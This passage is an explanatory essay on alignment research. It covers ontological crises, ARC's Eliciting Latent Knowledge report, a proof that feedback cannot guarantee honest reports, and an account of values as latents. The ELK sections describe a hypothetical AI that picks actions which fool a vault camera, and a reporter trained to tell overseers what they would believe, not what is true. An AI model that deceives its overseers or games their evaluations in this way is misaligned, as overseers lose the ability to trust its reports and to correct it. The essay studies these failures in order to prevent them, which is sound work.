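An agent that replaces its own world model needs such a map too. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer has a clear meaning. The Alignment Forum's entry *ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it.

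Let $U$ be a utility function on the states of the old model, $O_0$. De Blanc's method is to find a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model, $O_1$, to those of the old one, and to use

$$U' = U \circ \phi$$

as the new utility function. The agent evaluates a new state by translating it into old terms and applying its old goal. The map may be uncertain, so it assigns each new state a set of probabilities over old states.

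To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map, here called $\psi$, that runs from old states to new ones. He looks for the pair that best allows each model to simulate the other. Let $T^a$ hold a model's probabilities for moving between states after action $a$, and let $A$ hold its probabilities for what the agent will observe in each state. The pair should minimise

$$\sum_a D\big(T_1^a \,\|\, \psi T_0^a \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_a D\big(T_0^a \,\|\, \phi T_1^a \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big)$$

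where $D$ measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first. The first term, for example, compares two ways of predicting an action's result. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the state into old terms, predicts with the old model and translates back. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the terms with $A$, which would make the matrices impossible to multiply. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

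In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to be at the right end, so its utilities for the four squares are $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the old and new corridors and improved them in small steps. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor translate into the two ends of the old one, the new second square into the old second, and the new fourth into the old third. The middle square counts as the old second with a probability of 0.503 and as the old third with 0.496. Under this map the five new squares have utilities of $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent still wants to be at the right end, as one would hope.

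Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to be in the third of four squares, its new utilities would be $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$, which makes the fourth square best and the middle one about half as good. If it had wanted to be as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, its new utilities would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. A step at either end of the corridor would then be worth twice as much as a step near the middle. Someone who cared about distance would have preferred equal steps of 0.75, but the old goal doesn't determine which version is right, because it included no value for a square between the second and third.

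The best map is also far from exact. An agent that moves right from the middle square is certain to reach the fourth square. Predicting the result of that move through the old model, with de Blanc's values for both maps, gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also always produces an answer, even when the old states refer to nothing, because the probabilities that $\phi$ gives to the old states must add up to 1 for each new state. If the old model had contained happy and unhappy ghosts, the method would interpret each state of a world without ghosts as some mixture of the two, and the agent would get no warning that its goal had referred to nothing real.

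### Eliciting latent knowledge

People could keep a goal in their own terms and ask an AI about the world, instead of translating the goal into the AI's model. Christiano's talk *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives an example close to the ball model, in which a network trained on video may infer the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame. The difficulty is getting the network to report what it has inferred.

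*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's predictor must somehow represent this trick to predict the video correctly, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

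To make this possible, they would train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal activity. They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's latents into human ones. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
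- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would believe after watching it.

People can tell what happened in every training case, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same error. Their answers differ when the footage misleads people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

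If people mislabel 2% of the training cases in a predictable way, training favours the wrong reporter. The direct translator is marked wrong for answering those cases correctly, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to make training prefer the direct translator, and look for a case in which each would fail. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. A reporter that simulates the fooled observers would make errors on these examples, but one that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would not. This second reporter would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human knows.

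Another way is to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world. But if the predictor's model is large and very different from ours, a translator for it could be even more complex than the human simulator.

A third proposal is to penalise reporters for relying on the last stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the human simulator needs the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain would finish sooner than an honest one.

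Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples only need to be possible. They show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work, but they don't establish how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### A proof for part of the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes part of this reasoning as theorems. It defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. An agent that knows enough about its environment will be truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

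The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which do as well as possible on the training objective under every change of conditions considered. The first theorem is that if evaluators make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will report what the evaluators would believe. The second is that even if evaluations are perfect during training, training may still produce an agent that reports the evaluators' beliefs if the evaluators would make mistakes under some other conditions and the training method does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training.

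The second theorem shows that feedback on answers alone can't guarantee honesty, however careful the evaluators are during training. It doesn't give a probability of dishonesty, and it doesn't cover methods that favor honest agents, perhaps because they examine an agent's internal activity.

Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Solving the pointers problem would therefore not remove the impossibility. The paper leaves open what an honest answer would be when a question is about something with no counterpart in the agent's model, such as ghosts if the agent has no latent for them.

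### Values as fictional latents

The latents discussed so far are things that people value. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are latents too. They say the brain receives reward signals, such as pleasure or disgust, and treats them as evidence about what the person values. In their view, values are real only in the way that Harry Potter or the squirgle is. They refer to nothing in the physical world, but assuming they exist makes the rewards much easier to predict or compress.

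This allows people to be wrong about their values. Someone may think they want power at almost any cost, then feel unexpectedly squeamish when they have to hurt someone to get it. If they would always have felt that way, only their beliefs about their values have changed. But if having children changes what someone finds rewarding for years afterwards, it makes more sense to say that their values have changed. A drug rush is different again, because it is a fault in the reward signal and not evidence about values. Similarly, when half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is faulty, not that the object on the screen has turned blue. An assistant that flooded someone's brain with reward would therefore not be satisfying their values.

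Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their account depends on the empirical claim that some consistent set of values compresses a person's rewards well. If none does, a sceptic would be right to say there are no values to discover.

Among several objections, one commenter noted that rats normally find strong salt unpleasant but find it rewarding when they are short of salt. It seems more helpful to say that the rats always value a stable salt balance than that their values reverse. The authors reply that we should use whichever description compresses the rewards better. This answers the case of the rats, but it makes the number of times someone's values have changed depend on a trade-off between fit and simplicity, which doesn't always have a single best solution.

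Another commenter notes that some people say a drug hijacks their reward system, while others say they love the drug. The commenter thinks the difference is whether people like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, and doubts that the first group has correctly detected interference. The authors answer that people can assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who pursues it. This explains the difference between the groups, but doesn't provide a test for whether a reward signal is faulty. People can recognise that a television is faulty when half the screen is blue because they know how televisions work, independently of the programme.

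A third commenter imagined losing all reward signals and receiving a device to program new ones. People in this position would probably try to restore something like their old rewards, guided by what they remember valuing. Their values would then determine the rewards, so the rewards could hardly be evidence about the values. The authors compare this to an engineer who rebuilds a lost database from temporary copies. This is an unusual case, and the database is still normally the source of truth. The comparison is reasonable as long as the copies match what was lost. But if someone's memory and their old rewards had disagreed about what they valued, the comparison would imply that the memory was wrong, which the person might not accept.
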